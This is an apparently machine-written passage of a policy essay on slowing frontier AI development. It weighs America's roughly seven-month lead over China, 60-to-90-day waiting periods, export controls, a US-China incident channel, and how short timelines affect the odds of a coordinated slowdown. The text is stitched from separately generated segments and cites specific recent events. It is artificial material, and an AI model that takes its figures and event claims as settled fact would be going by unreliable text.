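The usual objection to slowing down is that China would not do the same. Epoch AI finds that China's best models are on average about seven months behind American ones, so how strong the objection is should depend on how long a given proposal would delay the Americans.

The 60-to-90-day wait would slow a company surprisingly little. If each new model speeds up research by 20%, as assumed earlier for Anthropic's 14-day wait, the company loses 10 to 15 days of progress per model. With four such models a year, it loses 40 to 60 days, so a seven-month lead would last at least three and a half years even if China never waited. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the same rule would use up the lead in one to two years. The Americans would have that long to seek a similar commitment from China, which they would badly need by the end.

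Amodei also wants to protect the lead by limiting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, strengthening protection against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger in practice than Amodei does, because a follower that catches up may not be able to advance the frontier itself.

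The objection is stronger against a long American halt. After a year without new American models, Chinese developers might well have caught up, although they would have had less to copy. The objection has no force against a halt that included China, unless one doubts that China would agree to it and comply.

The evidence on that is limited but has improved. On 25 September the United States announced the incident channel and a dialogue on superintelligence with China, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The channel does not require anyone to train smaller models, but it gives two governments that distrust each other some practice in reporting embarrassing facts, which any inspection system would need.

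Export controls have the same two opposing effects as Alder's lead. They reduce China's chance of winning an open race, which should make a deal more attractive to China, but they also give it a reason to think the Americans want to win. Buterin suggests that outsiders who expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution will want a share of it, and will not willingly let a few companies in one country decide who gets access.

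### When there is little time

Short timelines are usually an argument against relying on treaties, which still need an inspection system after countries sign them. If dangerous AI is two years away, a campaign that needs four years to succeed would come too late.

But the yearly chance of success can also rise as the danger becomes visible, which can make up for having less time. Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of winning a general slowdown in each of five quiet years, or about 23% overall. If dangerous AI is only two years away, but incidents like the one at Hugging Face raise the yearly chance to 15%, the overall chance is about 28%.

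It can also change the incentives, since companies and governments that raise their estimate of the danger from 20% to 50% no longer want to race alone. A slowdown is also worth more late in AI development, if Amodei and Christiano are right that most useful safety work requires models that are nearly dangerous.

All this favours steps that could take effect within months, such as a waiting period, a shared measure of progress or a promise among three companies. Each would also make a later treaty easier to check. The alarm may not last, though. Anthropic and OpenAI released new frontier models in November, and after a year without another serious incident, the same officials could be less willing to act, even if the danger had grown.
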